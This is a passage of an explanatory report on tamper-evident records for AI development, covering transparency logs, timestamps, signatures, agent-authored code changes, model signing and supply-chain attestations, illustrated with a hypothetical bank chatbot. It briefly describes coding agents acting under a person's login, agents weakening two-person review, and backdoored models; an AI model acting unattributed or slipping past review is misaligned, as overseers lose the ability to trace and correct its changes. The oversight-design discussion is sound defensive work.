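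Tamper evidence depends on regular checks. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will audit a certain state can tamper with it undetected. They want whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting signed state to auditors immediately.

### Certificate Transparency in practice

When a browser opens a bank's website, it relies on a certificate, a signed file in which a certification authority vouches that a key belongs to that site. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, that party may be able to impersonate the site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs, which return a signed promise to include them within a fixed time. Browsers can refuse certificates that lack such promises, and site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

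In September 2015, under the first version of the system, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued it, and Symantec said it was part of internal testing. Symantec's first review counted 23 test certificates. Google soon found more in the logs, and a wider review found another 164 covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. Google then required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016. Chrome had required logging for the type of certificate issued for google.com only since January 2015, so the certificate might never have reached a log if Thawte had issued it a year earlier.

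The logs worked here because an affected outsider read them. The case is good evidence for publishing records, but it doesn't test the defences against split views, since a certification authority was at fault, not a log operator. Detection can also come late because, according to Laurie and colleagues, a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice the log's maximum delay before anyone can audit it.

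AI development lacks much of what made public certificate logs possible. Certificates are already public, while a bank's approvals and waivers for its chatbot are confidential. Browsers can force certificate authorities to log certificates by rejecting any that are missing from the logs, but no comparable software stands between an AI developer and its customers. A site owner also knows which certificates it ordered, whereas a mortgage customer doesn't know which approvals the bank's chatbot should have.

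Some AI designs also depend on the log operator being honest. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) describe an Intel Labs system that records a model's history, and they treat its transparency service as trusted. They expect both model vendors and independent parties to run such services. If a vendor runs its own, outsiders must trust the firm they want to check, unless independent witnesses countersign the log.

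### Trusted timestamps

The time in a log entry comes from the bank's own computer, and an administrator can set that clock to any date. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service. In the simplest scheme in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), a client sends the hash of a document to the service, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The service never sees the document. RFC 3161, a widely used internet standard from 2001, works the same way.

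A dishonest service could still collude with a client to sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta address this by putting data from the previous request into every certificate and telling each client who made the next request. The service then cannot postdate a document, because it would need hashes that nobody has submitted yet, or backdate one, because it has already issued the certificates from that time. A sceptic can check a certificate by asking the neighbouring clients for theirs, then asking their neighbours, and so on. To cheat, the service would need to fake a chain longer than the most persistent sceptic would check.

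"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" offers an alternative with no central service. A public formula uses the document's hash to select *k* users, who each sign the hash and the date. A forger must keep altering the document until the formula selects only accomplices. If a fraction ε of the users is corrupt, this takes about 1/εᵏ attempts. With half of them corrupt and *k* = 40, that is about a trillion. A similar rule could stop a bank from picking friendly witnesses for its log.

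A trusted timestamp proves that a file existed by the stamped time. If the approval of T2 was stamped on 9 March, it existed by then. If it was stamped on 16 June, the committee may have decided in June, or it may have decided in March and filed the paperwork late. Haber and Stornetta say that when time can pass before stamping, a timestamp is evidence only that nobody has backdated the document. Someone could also have both an approval and a refusal stamped on 9 March and later produce whichever suited the bank. The timestamping service wouldn't detect this because it receives only hashes. A witnessed log makes this harder because both files would have numbered entries in it.

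Showing that a document is no older than a certain date takes a different method. Bayer and colleagues explain that the document must contain something nobody could have predicted, such as a hash published that morning. If the test report contains the latest root of another firm's log, the bank's evaluators could not have written that version before that root existed.

AI records may also have to outlast today's cryptography. Bayer and colleagues show that a firm can preserve an old timestamp by having the document and its certificate stamped together under a newer method before anyone breaks the old method. Haber and Stornetta had suggested renewing only the certificate, but that fails if attackers learn to find two documents with the same hash, since the old certificate would then fit both.

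### Write-once storage, witnessed logs and blockchains

Hashes and witnesses reveal changes but can't stop anyone from destroying the file. If the bank wipes its log, the witnesses can show that ten entries existed, but not what they contained. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes write-once hardware, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. Cloud providers now sell a software equivalent, storage that blocks changes until a set date.

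A blockchain is a hash chain that many computers maintain together under a common rule for choosing the next block. A bank would normally publish only its log's root there and keep the entries private. To change a root after publication, the bank would have to control most of the network's computing power or, in some systems, most of the money that participants have pledged.

| Method | Whom readers must trust | Main costs | What can still go wrong |
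|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage provider and whoever configures it | Space that nobody can free before the set date | The owner can fill a second store with a different history |
| Witnessed log | Enough witnesses not to help the operator cheat | Independent organizations must run witnesses for years | The owner can destroy or withhold the entries |
| Public blockchain | A majority of the network, by computing power or money pledged | Fees, waiting time and permanent publication of the root | The owner can destroy or withhold the entries |

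Crosby and Wallach object to write-only appliances because their security depends on the appliance working correctly, whereas a cryptographic log has to produce proof that it is working correctly. The objection is fair if the appliance is the only safeguard. But an appliance that holds a second copy of a witnessed log keeps the entries themselves, which witnesses can't do.

A blockchain seems to be more than most AI developers need. It uses an expensive process to let strangers agree on the next block without anyone in charge, which matters when they are transferring money. A bank's log has an obvious operator, and readers only need assurance that everyone sees the same version. A few independent witnesses can provide that assurance at lower cost, if someone can persuade them to serve. A private blockchain run by a few firms is much like a group of witnesses, because readers still have to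 trust the firms not to collude. A public blockchain makes the most sense when the parties can't agree on any witnesses.

### False entries

None of these methods checks whether an entry is true. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious client could insert garbage. They promise only that once an entry is correctly inserted, nobody can hide or alter it unnoticed. Certificate logs have the same limit. They accepted a certificate for google.com that Thawte had wrongly issued, and Google recognized the error.

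Suppose Engineer A logs a passing score on 26 January for an irregular-income test that he never ran. The program hashes the entry, five witnesses countersign the log's new state, and a timestamping service confirms the date. Ten years later, an auditor can verify that the bank recorded this score in January and that nobody has changed it since. She would need an independent record to find out that the test never took place.

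## Signatures and non-repudiation

If Engineer A had signed his false test score, the bank could try to hold him responsible for it. This is the main reason to add signatures to an audit trail, since hashes and witnesses protect an entry without showing who vouches for it. But a valid signature shows only that somebody used a certain private key to sign certain bytes. A review board needs to know that a particular person with the authority to approve a change understood and approved it.

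### From a key to a decision

Entry 8 in BankGPT's log is the 17 March approval that opened the chatbot to all users. If the chair of the model risk committee signed it, the signature matches a public key that the bank's directory lists under her account. But anyone who can edit the directory could have put a different key there. Someone else may also have used her account, such as an assistant who knew her password or a colleague at her unlocked laptop.

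Even if a committee chair signed in person, she may have already left the committee by then. Her key would still produce valid signatures, so an auditor needs a dated record of who held which role and what that role allowed. A staff list from the time of the audit isn't enough, because the audit may take place years later.

The chair may also have signed something other than what she saw. Her computer signs the hash of a file, and she has probably read only a summary of that file on an approval page. A faulty or hacked page could display one model and submit another. McCullagh and Caelli (2000) point out in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* that a person who signs on paper controls the whole act, whereas a computer user relies on the machine to attach the signature to the intended document and nothing else.

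In the BankGPT case, entry 8 names the model but not the prompt template, so the chair's signature couldn't show that she approved T2, even if the page was accurate and she knew about the template. An approval should include the hash of everything that will run, and the page should show in plain words what has changed since the last approval. Even then, a signature can't establish whether the signer understood what she approved.

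### What "non-repudiation" means

Security engineers want signatures to provide non-repudiation, but they define the term in different ways. The *non-repudiation* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists several definitions. One, from NIST's digital signature standard, is that a third party can verify that data came from "a specific entity in possession of the private key". Another, from its catalogue of security controls, is protection against an individual who falsely denies an action, such as approving information. Mathematics can provide the first if the key pair is sound, but the second also depends on the directory, the login and the approval page.

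Lawyers object to the stronger meaning because, according to McCullagh and Caelli, a person can always dispute a signature in law. She can call it a forgery, or accept that it is hers but say that someone obtained it by fraud, undue influence or unfair advantage. The chair could agree that her key signed the approval and still claim that a thief used it, that a director threatened her job, or that the page misled her.

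McCullagh and Caelli worried most about who bears the burden of proof. When someone disputes a signature on paper, the party relying on it normally has to show that it is genuine. If a valid digital signature shifts that burden to the signer, the chair would have to prove that malware she never noticed had taken her key. Witnesses have long guarded against false denials of paper signatures, but a digital signature is checked after the signing, and the check doesn't reveal who was at the keyboard. McCullagh and Caelli concluded that neither side can prove its case unless people sign on trusted systems, meaning computers that independent evaluators have examined and that do only what their specification allows.

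*The Myth of Non-Repudiation*, a 2012 commentary on the Canadian legal site Slaw, attributes the ambitious use of the term to some engineers and to the marketing staff of e-signature vendors. One definition in Fraunhofer's *Non repudiation*, an international collection, comes with a sensible note that only someone with authority to resolve disputes can finally determine non-repudiation.

Signatures are still useful evidence, even though the critics are right about the word "non-repudiation". If the chair keeps her key safe, her signature rules out almost everyone else, and to deny it she has to give a specific explanation that investigators can check against login records and minutes. Stealing a key has also become harder since 2000, when McCullagh and Caelli described malware that searches a disk for a key file. Many firms now issue hardware tokens, which hold the private key on a chip that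 won't release it, but malware can still use an unlocked token to sign the wrong file.

### Proof of origin and proof of receipt

A sender's signature on a message is proof of origin, because it links the message to the sender, but it doesn't show that anyone received the message. Suppose the supplier of BankGPT's base model signs a warning that the model handles irregular incomes badly, and the bank later says the warning never arrived. To answer the bank, the supplier needs proof of receipt, such as the bank's own signature on the hash of the warning.

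ISO/IEC 13888-1 (*Information security — Non-repudiation*) treats non-repudiation of origin and non-repudiation of delivery as separate services. A draft ISO guideline that McCullagh and Caelli quote splits delivery into receipt and knowledge, where knowledge means that the recipient recognized the content of the message. An automatic reply from a bank's server would prove receipt of a warning, but not that anyone had read it.

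The bank could also read the warning and refuse to sign for it. The draft guideline allows for this by having a third party carry the message. The carrier signs one statement when it accepts the message from the supplier and another when it delivers the message to the bank. A supplier that expects a dispute over who knew of a defect would do well to send its warnings this way.

### A stolen key and a disputed approval

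Suppose the chair reports on 18 March that someone has stolen her key. The bank revokes the key by publishing a notice that nobody should accept new signatures made with it. In June, investigators find the approval dated 17 March, and the chair says she never signed it.

The date in the file doesn't help, because a thief who signs on 20 March can type "17 March". Without better evidence of the time, the auditors must either accept any forgery with an early date or reject everything the key ever signed, including years of real approvals. A trusted timestamp on the signature changes this:

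| Trusted timestamp | What the auditors can conclude |
|---|---|
| None | The signature could date from before or after the revocation, so they need other evidence |
| 17 March | The signature existed before the revocation, so the revocation alone doesn't invalidate it |
| 20 March | Nothing shows that the signature existed before the revocation, so they should reject it |

The approval passes the usual check because it is stamped 17 March, but the chair may still be telling the truth. The revocation records when she reported the theft, and the thief may have had the key for a week by then. The auditors would have to check which computer made the signature, what else the key signed that week, and whether the committee's minutes mention the decision. The stamp does prevent the chair from cancelling a real approval she regrets simply by reporting a theft the next day. She would have to claim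 that the theft came before the stamp, and investigators could test that claim.

The timestamp has to cover the signature itself, as *Timestamps*, a guide from the software-signing project Sigstore, recommends. A timestamp on the approval text alone would show that the text existed on 17 March, but a thief could have signed it later.

### Shared accounts

Suppose five engineers share an account called mlops-team, and the switch to T2 has a valid signature from that account. Each of the five can truthfully say that the other four had the same key, and a former colleague may have kept a copy. In an older glossary, NIST defines accountability as a requirement to trace an entity's actions "uniquely to that entity", but the bank can trace this change only to the shared account.

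The approvals in BankGPT's log similarly name only the model risk committee, so an investigator can't tell who attended, who objected, or who filed the form. Each member who votes should sign separately. Shared accounts are harder to avoid for automated pipelines, which have to run at night when nobody is logged in. A pipeline can reasonably sign under its own name if each entry also identifies the person or rule that triggered it.

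### Keyless signing with Sigstore

Long-lived keys cause much of this trouble, because people lose them, copy them and lend them to colleagues. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, lets people sign with an ordinary login instead. Its developers call the method keyless signing, although it does use a key for a few minutes. If the chair used it for her approval, the steps would be:

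1. A program on her computer creates a new key pair in memory.
2. She logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, and the provider issues a token that vouches for her identity.
3. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties her email address to the new public key. The certificate is valid for 10 minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*.
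4. The program signs the approval and destroys the private key.
5. The program sends the approval's hash, the signature and the public key to Rekor, a public transparency log, which records the event.

When an auditor checks the approval a year later, the certificate will have expired. She can still verify the approval by confirming that the signature matches the file, that Fulcio issued the certificate to the chair's address, and that a timestamp places the signature within the 10 minutes when the certificate was valid.

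The result therefore depends heavily on the timestamp. In Rekor's first version, the timestamp comes from the log's own clock and lies outside the Merkle tree, so the operator could change it undetected. The second version leaves timestamps to a separate authority. Sigstore had planned to make the second version the default on its public service, but now intends to keep the first there for the foreseeable future. With either version, users can add a timestamp from a separate authority, and a firm that expects disputes should do so.

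Keyless signing largely removes the stolen-key problem, since the key no longer exists and the certificate expires before anyone would revoke it. A thief would instead try to steal the chair's login and use it to obtain new certificates in her name. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity. Anyone who relies on the signature therefore trusts the provider to keep impostors out of the chair's account and never to issue a false token. Fulcio publishes every certificate it issues but doesn't monitor the log, so the chair has to check it for certificates she never requested, as site owners do under Certificate Transparency.

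A bank's staff usually log in through a system that the bank's administrators run. An administrator who can reset the chair's password may be able to sign as her. A bank can also host its own copy of Sigstore, but it would then control the certificates and the log too, and would again need independent witnesses.

### Requiring several approvals

One stolen login is enough to forge the chair's approval. Under a two-person rule, the deployment system applies a change only after two people have signed it. More generally, a threshold rule requires signatures from any *k* of *n* authorized people. If the bank required three of its five committee members to sign, a forger would need three logins, and the committee could still act with two members away.

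Suppose each of the five members had a 1% chance of losing control of a login in a given month. If these risks were independent, the chance of three or more members losing control in the same month would be about 1 in 100,000. The actual chance is higher because the risks aren't independent. One convincing phishing email or one rogue administrator could compromise all five logins.

All the signatures must cover the same hash, or Engineer B could edit the template after the first member had signed. The system must also count people, not accounts, and exclude whoever wrote the change. Members can instead hold shares of a single key and jointly produce one signature. One signature is more compact, but with many such schemes nobody can tell afterwards which members took part, so separate signatures suit an audit trail better.

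Requiring two signatures does not guarantee two separate judgements, because each signer may rely on the other to read the test report.

### Changes made by AI agents

This section has so far assumed that a person made each change. But according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic counted the lines itself and acknowledges in a footnote that its attribution process has gaps. So even a company that builds coding agents has an incomplete record of which code they wrote.

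If Engineer B had asked a coding agent to shorten BankGPT's answers, and the agent had written T2 using her login, the log would record the change as hers. *AI Identity* (2026), which reviews identity standards for agents, warns that such impersonation and fixed keys with broad access both destroy accountability.

An agent with its own key avoids this confusion. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) announced that the code-hosting site's agent now signs every commit, or recorded set of changes, and that the site marks these commits as "Verified". The signature shows that the agent made the commit and that nobody has altered it, but not that anyone has checked the code. A review board also can't question or penalize Copilot.

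The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation forbids AI agents from adding the Signed-off-by line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, add that line and take full responsibility. A separate Assisted-by line names the agent and the model version.

An audit trail can include both the agent's signature and the person's, as long as the agent's records where the change came from and the person's records who accepted it. GitHub already does something close to this. *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that each commit names Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as co-author, with a link to the logs of the agent's session. However, that person may never have read the result, so a co-author line shouldn't count as an approval.

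Agents can also undermine the two-person rule. If the rule only stops authors from approving their own work, an engineer could have an agent write a change and then approve it herself, without a second person seeing it. The rule also needs to stop whoever instructed the agent from approving the change.

### What a delegated credential records

To change a template, the agent also needs permission to use the bank's systems. Many services handle this with OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. *AI Identity* describes an extension in which the agent presents its own credential along with the user's token and receives a new token that names the user and the agent in separate fields. The bank's prompt store can then log that the coding agent acted for Engineer B.

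Other proposals would record more. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), the user logs in, registers the agent and then issues it a delegation token. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) sets out what such a token might contain. It requires the identity of whoever most recently delegated authority and recommends a stated purpose. It makes limits on the agent's actions optional, along with the full chain of delegations.

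That last choice could be a problem for audit trails. If Engineer B instructs a planning agent, which then starts a coding agent, the required field in the coding agent's token names the planning agent. Engineer B appears only in the chain, which the token may omit. A bank that wants to trace every change to a person should require the chain.

Even a complete token records only a permission that someone gave in advance. Suppose Engineer B let the agent edit templates for eight hours to "shorten answers". The token covers every edit the agent made in that time. If the agent deleted an instruction to ask customers about irregular income, the token can't show whether the engineer noticed.

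### When changes outrun reviewers

Somebody therefore has to countersign the change itself, and that signature is worth little if they had no time to read the change. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging) from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

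| Share of all pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Company labelled as AI-authored | Near zero | About 90% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Among the changes that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%. Digital signatures on the approvals would have been equally valid with or without a comment.

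The figures don't prove that reviewers became careless, since someone can read a change closely and have nothing to add. The share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, although He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects. AI-authored changes were also about as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, so reviewers don't seem to have singled out AI work for less scrutiny. The data cover ordinary code review at a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools. A risk committee that approves a few model releases a year has more time for each. Anthropic faces the same pressure, however, and reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there.

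A reviewer at the bank with two hours a day to check 40 changes would have three minutes for each. If one of those changes harmed a customer, her signature could make her another of Elish's moral crumple zones, blamed for a fault she had little chance of finding.

Automated review can do some of the work of human reviewers. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer checks proposed changes before they merge, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But if the same model writes and reviews a change, it may overlook its own mistakes, so its approval shouldn't count as the second signature under a two-person rule.

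Human signatures would be more useful if each one stated what the signer did, such as reading the whole change, reading a summary or relying on named tests. He and colleagues recommend that firms decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer examine. In an audit trail, a named manager could sign that policy, and each change merged under it would link to the policy and to the results of the automated checks. If T2 had gone live this way, investigators would know that nobody had read it and which manager had signed the policy allowing that.

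## Signed statements about how a model was built

Firms usually keep their logs internal, even when they distribute their models to customers. The bank behind BankGPT can't read its base-model supplier's log, so it has to rely on what the supplier provides with the model to learn about its history. The supplier can include a signed statement, which anyone with its public key can check. The simplest statements cover only the model's files, while others describe the data, code and steps that produced them.

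### Model signing

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration and a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model processes. If the supplier signed each file separately, an attacker could pair new weights with an old configuration, and every signature would still be valid.

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) avoids this by using one signature for the whole set. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published it in June 2025. The signing program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. The publisher can use a bare key, a certificate or Sigstore's keyless signing. To check a download, the bank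 verifies the signature, hashes its own copies of the files and compares the results with the manifest.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM's *granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that IBM signed all the Granite 4.0 models it released on Hugging Face in October 2025. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still describes signing as "an experimental feature". IBM used keyless signing up to version 4.2 and a conventional certificate from version 5.0.

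OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. Authors upload a model as usual, and Kaggle signs it under their account's identity. OpenSSF calls this both an integration and an experiment, so it may not be a regular feature. Automatic signing is convenient for authors, but because Kaggle both verifies the account and makes the signature, anyone who took control of Kaggle could sign a tampered model in an author's name.

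*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, claims that signing completely eliminates the risk that a dishonest or hacked model hub will alter a model. This is true only if developers sign the model before uploading it and users check the signature.

It is unclear how many other large developers sign their models as of late 2026. They can do so without Hugging Face's help, as IBM does, because users can check the signature by running a command on their own computers. But signing does little for customers who can reach a model only through an online service, because they never receive a file to hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) adds that many people run a quantized copy, which a signature on the original weights doesn't cover.

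The time of signing matters too. NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, so the signature can't show whether an insider altered the weights between training and signing. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code during the company's build process, and the company then signed the infected software as usual.

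### The cost of hashing large models

Signing takes milliseconds, but the signer must first hash the whole model. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash algorithm. At that rate, the 131-gigabyte version of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's catalogue would take between six and seven minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take about 100 minutes.

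The hashing delay is negligible for a developer that signs once after weeks of training. It matters more to a firm that checks a model every time a server loads it, which Gan and Ghodsi recommend because an insider could tamper with a stored copy. A manifest reduces the delay by letting several processor cores hash different files at once, and CoSAI suggests splitting very large files into parts.

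Their system, Sentry, hashes the model on the graphics processor (GPU) as it loads. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The fastest version ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as Sigstore's method on a conventional processor. The 269-fold speedup was for SHA-3, a hash function that conventional processors compute slowly. For SHA-256, which many of them have special instructions for, the largest speedup was about 52-fold.

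Gan and Ghodsi tested no model larger than GPT2-XL, so the gain for a model spread over many GPUs is unknown. Sentry hashes the numbers in the GPU's memory, and these hashes won't match the file hashes in an OMS manifest, so the publisher would have to sign Sentry's hashes as well. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* mentions GPU hashing only as a possible future feature of the OMS software.

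Fine-tuning may change only a few layers of a model, but current tools must then measure the whole model again, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). Sentry can produce a separate hash for each layer, which an auditor could use to confirm that a fine-tuning run did not change the other layers.

Datasets need a different method because training programs shuffle the records. Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the records. If three records had the hashes 4, 9 and 2, the total would be 15 in any order, and adding a fourth record would take one more addition. Real lattice hashes are far longer. With small batches of text, checking the data took 76% of the loading and preparation time on a conventional processor, but 5% with Sentry. For images, the share fell from 41% to 13%.

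### The parts of a statement

OMS writes its manifest in a format from in-toto, an open-source framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. An in-toto statement has a subject, which identifies one or more files by their hashes, and a predicate, which is the claim about them. A label gives the predicate's type so that software can parse its fields. The statement and its signature go into an envelope, and the signing key identifies the signer.

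For the fine-tuning run that produced mortgage-v1, the statement might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes and plain labels in place of the official field names:

```
SUBJECT
  mortgage-v1        sha256: 9b1c...

PREDICATE            type: fine-tuning run
  base model         sha256: 4e07...
  dataset            sha256: c3d2...
  training code      commit: 7f3a...
  environment        sha256: 51aa...
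  settings           3 passes over the data, seed 42

SIGNER               the bank's training pipeline
```

The subject is the output of the run. The commit identifies the exact version of the training code, and the environment hash identifies a packaged copy of the software the run used. If the supplier later finds a fault in base model 4e07, the bank can search its statements for that hash to find every model it built from that base model.

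In the example, the training pipeline signs the statement, but the format would also allow Engineer A to type and sign one himself. He could list the wrong dataset by mistake or on purpose.

### SLSA levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements that grades how hard it is to forge a build attestation. Version 1.0, from 2023, has three build levels above zero:

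| Level | Requirement | What Engineer A would have to do to forge the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A statement of how the build ran exists | Type it |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the statement | Attack the platform, perhaps by having his training script steal its signing key |
| 3 | The platform also isolates runs from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's own scripts | Find a serious weakness in the platform |

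Even at level 3, the platform only has to make its best effort to list all the inputs, so a training run could reach that level without naming its dataset. Liu and Tsai point out that SLSA's format has general fields for inputs and build settings. They want a profile for quantized models that requires particular inputs to be listed. Fine-tuning needs a similar profile.

Level 3 would also be hard to reach on many training clusters, where the engineers who write the training scripts often administer the machines as well.

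### Checking that the right party did each step

One statement covers one step. To check a whole sequence, in-toto uses a signed policy called a layout, which lists the required steps, the keys that may sign for each, and the files that must pass from one step to the next. A layout for BankGPT could require the following:

1. The training pipeline fine-tunes the base model and signs a statement with the hash of the result.
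2. The evaluation team tests a model with that hash, together with a particular prompt template, and signs the report.
3. The deployment pipeline installs the same model and template, and lists the test report among its inputs.

The checking program confirms that an authorized key signed each statement and that the hashes match from step to step. The matching hashes also establish part of the order of the steps. Nobody could know the hash of mortgage-v1 before the training run produced the model, so a test report containing that hash must have come later. But testing and deployment both start from the same model, so the hashes don't show which came first. Without the last requirement, the bank could deploy the model before testing it.

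BankGPT would have failed this check twice. Engineer A started the training run and recorded the January scores, but the layout accepts test reports only from the evaluation team. In March, Engineer B replaced prompt template T1 with T2, whose hash appears in no test report. The check would have caught the switch only if the bank ran it for prompt changes as well as for new models.

A manager who can edit the layout could remove the testing step, so the bank should log changes to the layout and require several signatures for them.

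### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is an inventory of a product's components. For AI, the main formats are CycloneDX's ML-BOM and SPDX's AI profile, which extend standards first made for listing the parts of ordinary software. According to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, an AI bill of materials covers models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. Programs can read and search it more easily than a model card written as free text.

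An inventory typically doesn't show how the parts were combined. BankGPT's inventory could list the base model, the customer-service transcripts and the training code, and it might look the same whether the engineer trained on the transcripts once or five times. A build attestation would show how many times, because it records the settings of the run. CycloneDX has an optional section for describing how a product was made, but a description the supplier fills in afterwards is weaker evidence than a statement the training platform made during the run.

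A supplier can sign a CycloneDX or SPDX bill of materials like any other file, so the claim in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) that these formats provide no cryptographic verification is too strong. The signature would show who compiled the list, but not that it is complete.

Even unsigned information about components is scarce. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the tags of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Models trained from scratch have no base model to name, but nearly every model has training data.

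### The promotion gate

These statements make a difference only if someone acts on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a promotion gate, a checkpoint that an artifact must pass before a firm trains with it, fine-tunes it or deploys it.

The gate looks for two bundles of claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and timing of the run, and arrive as in-toto statements with Sigstore signatures. Release claims cover the file format, any embedded code, scan results, test summaries and the permissions the model needs, and arrive as an ML-BOM. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures present and scans the files for malicious code. If the firm has a sandbox (an isolated computer for running untrusted files), the gate can use its results too. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact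 and records the reasons.

In the paper's one worked example, a team downloads an unsigned third-party model in a file format that can run code when opened. The gate quarantines the model and requests a safer format or a signed history. If a sandbox test then showed the file starting unexpected programs or contacting outside servers, the gate would block the model.

The paper is a four-page position statement with an evaluation plan and no results. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a rare input triggers). They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect coverage score, so their planned count of false alarms on harmless artifacts matters just as much. They acknowledge that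 scanning can't reliably find subtle backdoors.

The scarcity of provenance may be the bigger obstacle. A gate that required a named training dataset would block more than nine in ten models on Hugging Face. Tan and colleagues don't assume that signed histories will be available, and they fall back on safe file formats and scanning when there is little evidence. But if most models are quarantined, staff will be under pressure to grant exceptions, which the plan rightly counts.

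### The IETF lifecycle-attestation draft

Sharif's document is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It proposes a chain of signed records for the training data, the weights, any quantized version, the deployment and each output. Every record contains the hash of the previous record, so a customer could in principle trace an answer from BankGPT back to a particular training dataset.

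A supplier that advertises compliance with the draft is following one person's proposal, not a standard. Its only author is Sharif, of the London firm CyberSecAI. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless the author updates it. The header gives "Standards Track" as the intended status, but that is Sharif's aim, not an IETF decision. The first version is dated 31 March 2026. Liu and Tsai list a second version, from 26 August, as an individual submission with no IETF stream, which means that no part of the organization has adopted it.

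### Signed statements that are false

A record can pass verification without anyone checking whether its claims are true, although supporters of these tools often promise "verifiable" provenance. In Sharif's sample record for training data, one field reads "all_licensed": true, and another gives the number of suspicious documents as zero. To verify the full chain, an auditor checks the signature on each record and confirms that the hashes match, but no step involves reading a licence. Sharif lists unproven claims about licensing among the threats that the framework addresses, yet the record shows only that the supplier signed the claim.

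The sample record also contains the root of a Merkle tree built from the training documents, so the supplier can give an inclusion proof for any of them. A novelist who suspects that the supplier used her book would gain little, because the supplier chooses which proofs to provide, and the tree can't prove that a document is absent. The hashes also won't match if her copy differs from the supplier's by a single space. And the supplier could have trained the model on documents it left out of the tree.

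CoSAI divides claims about models into three types, and they differ in how much a customer can check:

| Type of claim | Example | What the bank can check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The base model's files have these hashes | All of it, by hashing the files |
| Provenance | The supplier trained the model on this dataset with this code | The signer and the matching hashes, but not whether the run happened as described |
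| Property | The model scored 91% on a mortgage test | The score, if the bank can obtain the test and repeat it |

CoSAI acknowledges that it relies on trust for the rest. A customer decides which signers to believe, checks their signatures, and trusts a signer less if a claim turns out to be false. This works well when false claims are discovered. A false hash is discovered at once, but a false claim about training data may never be, because different training histories can produce models that behave alike. Losing trust also matters less to an anonymous uploader, who can open a new account, than to NVIDIA, which has a reputation to protect.

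The signature is still useful to the bank because, if the supplier's claim about licences proves false, the bank can show exactly what the supplier claimed, and the supplier can't quietly replace it with a more careful version. CoSAI also suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures", which seems backwards, because a signed false claim is evidence against whoever signed it. A signature can, however, clear a producer when someone else altered the model.

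Statements would be more informative if each signer covered only what they could know. A training pipeline can sign the hashes of the files it loaded, but it cannot determine whether the bank had the right to use them. The lawyer who read the licences should sign a separate statement that the bank had that right, with the dataset's hash as its subject. If that statement proves wrong, the bank will know whom to ask and which models it trained on those data.

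## Checking that the stated work was really done

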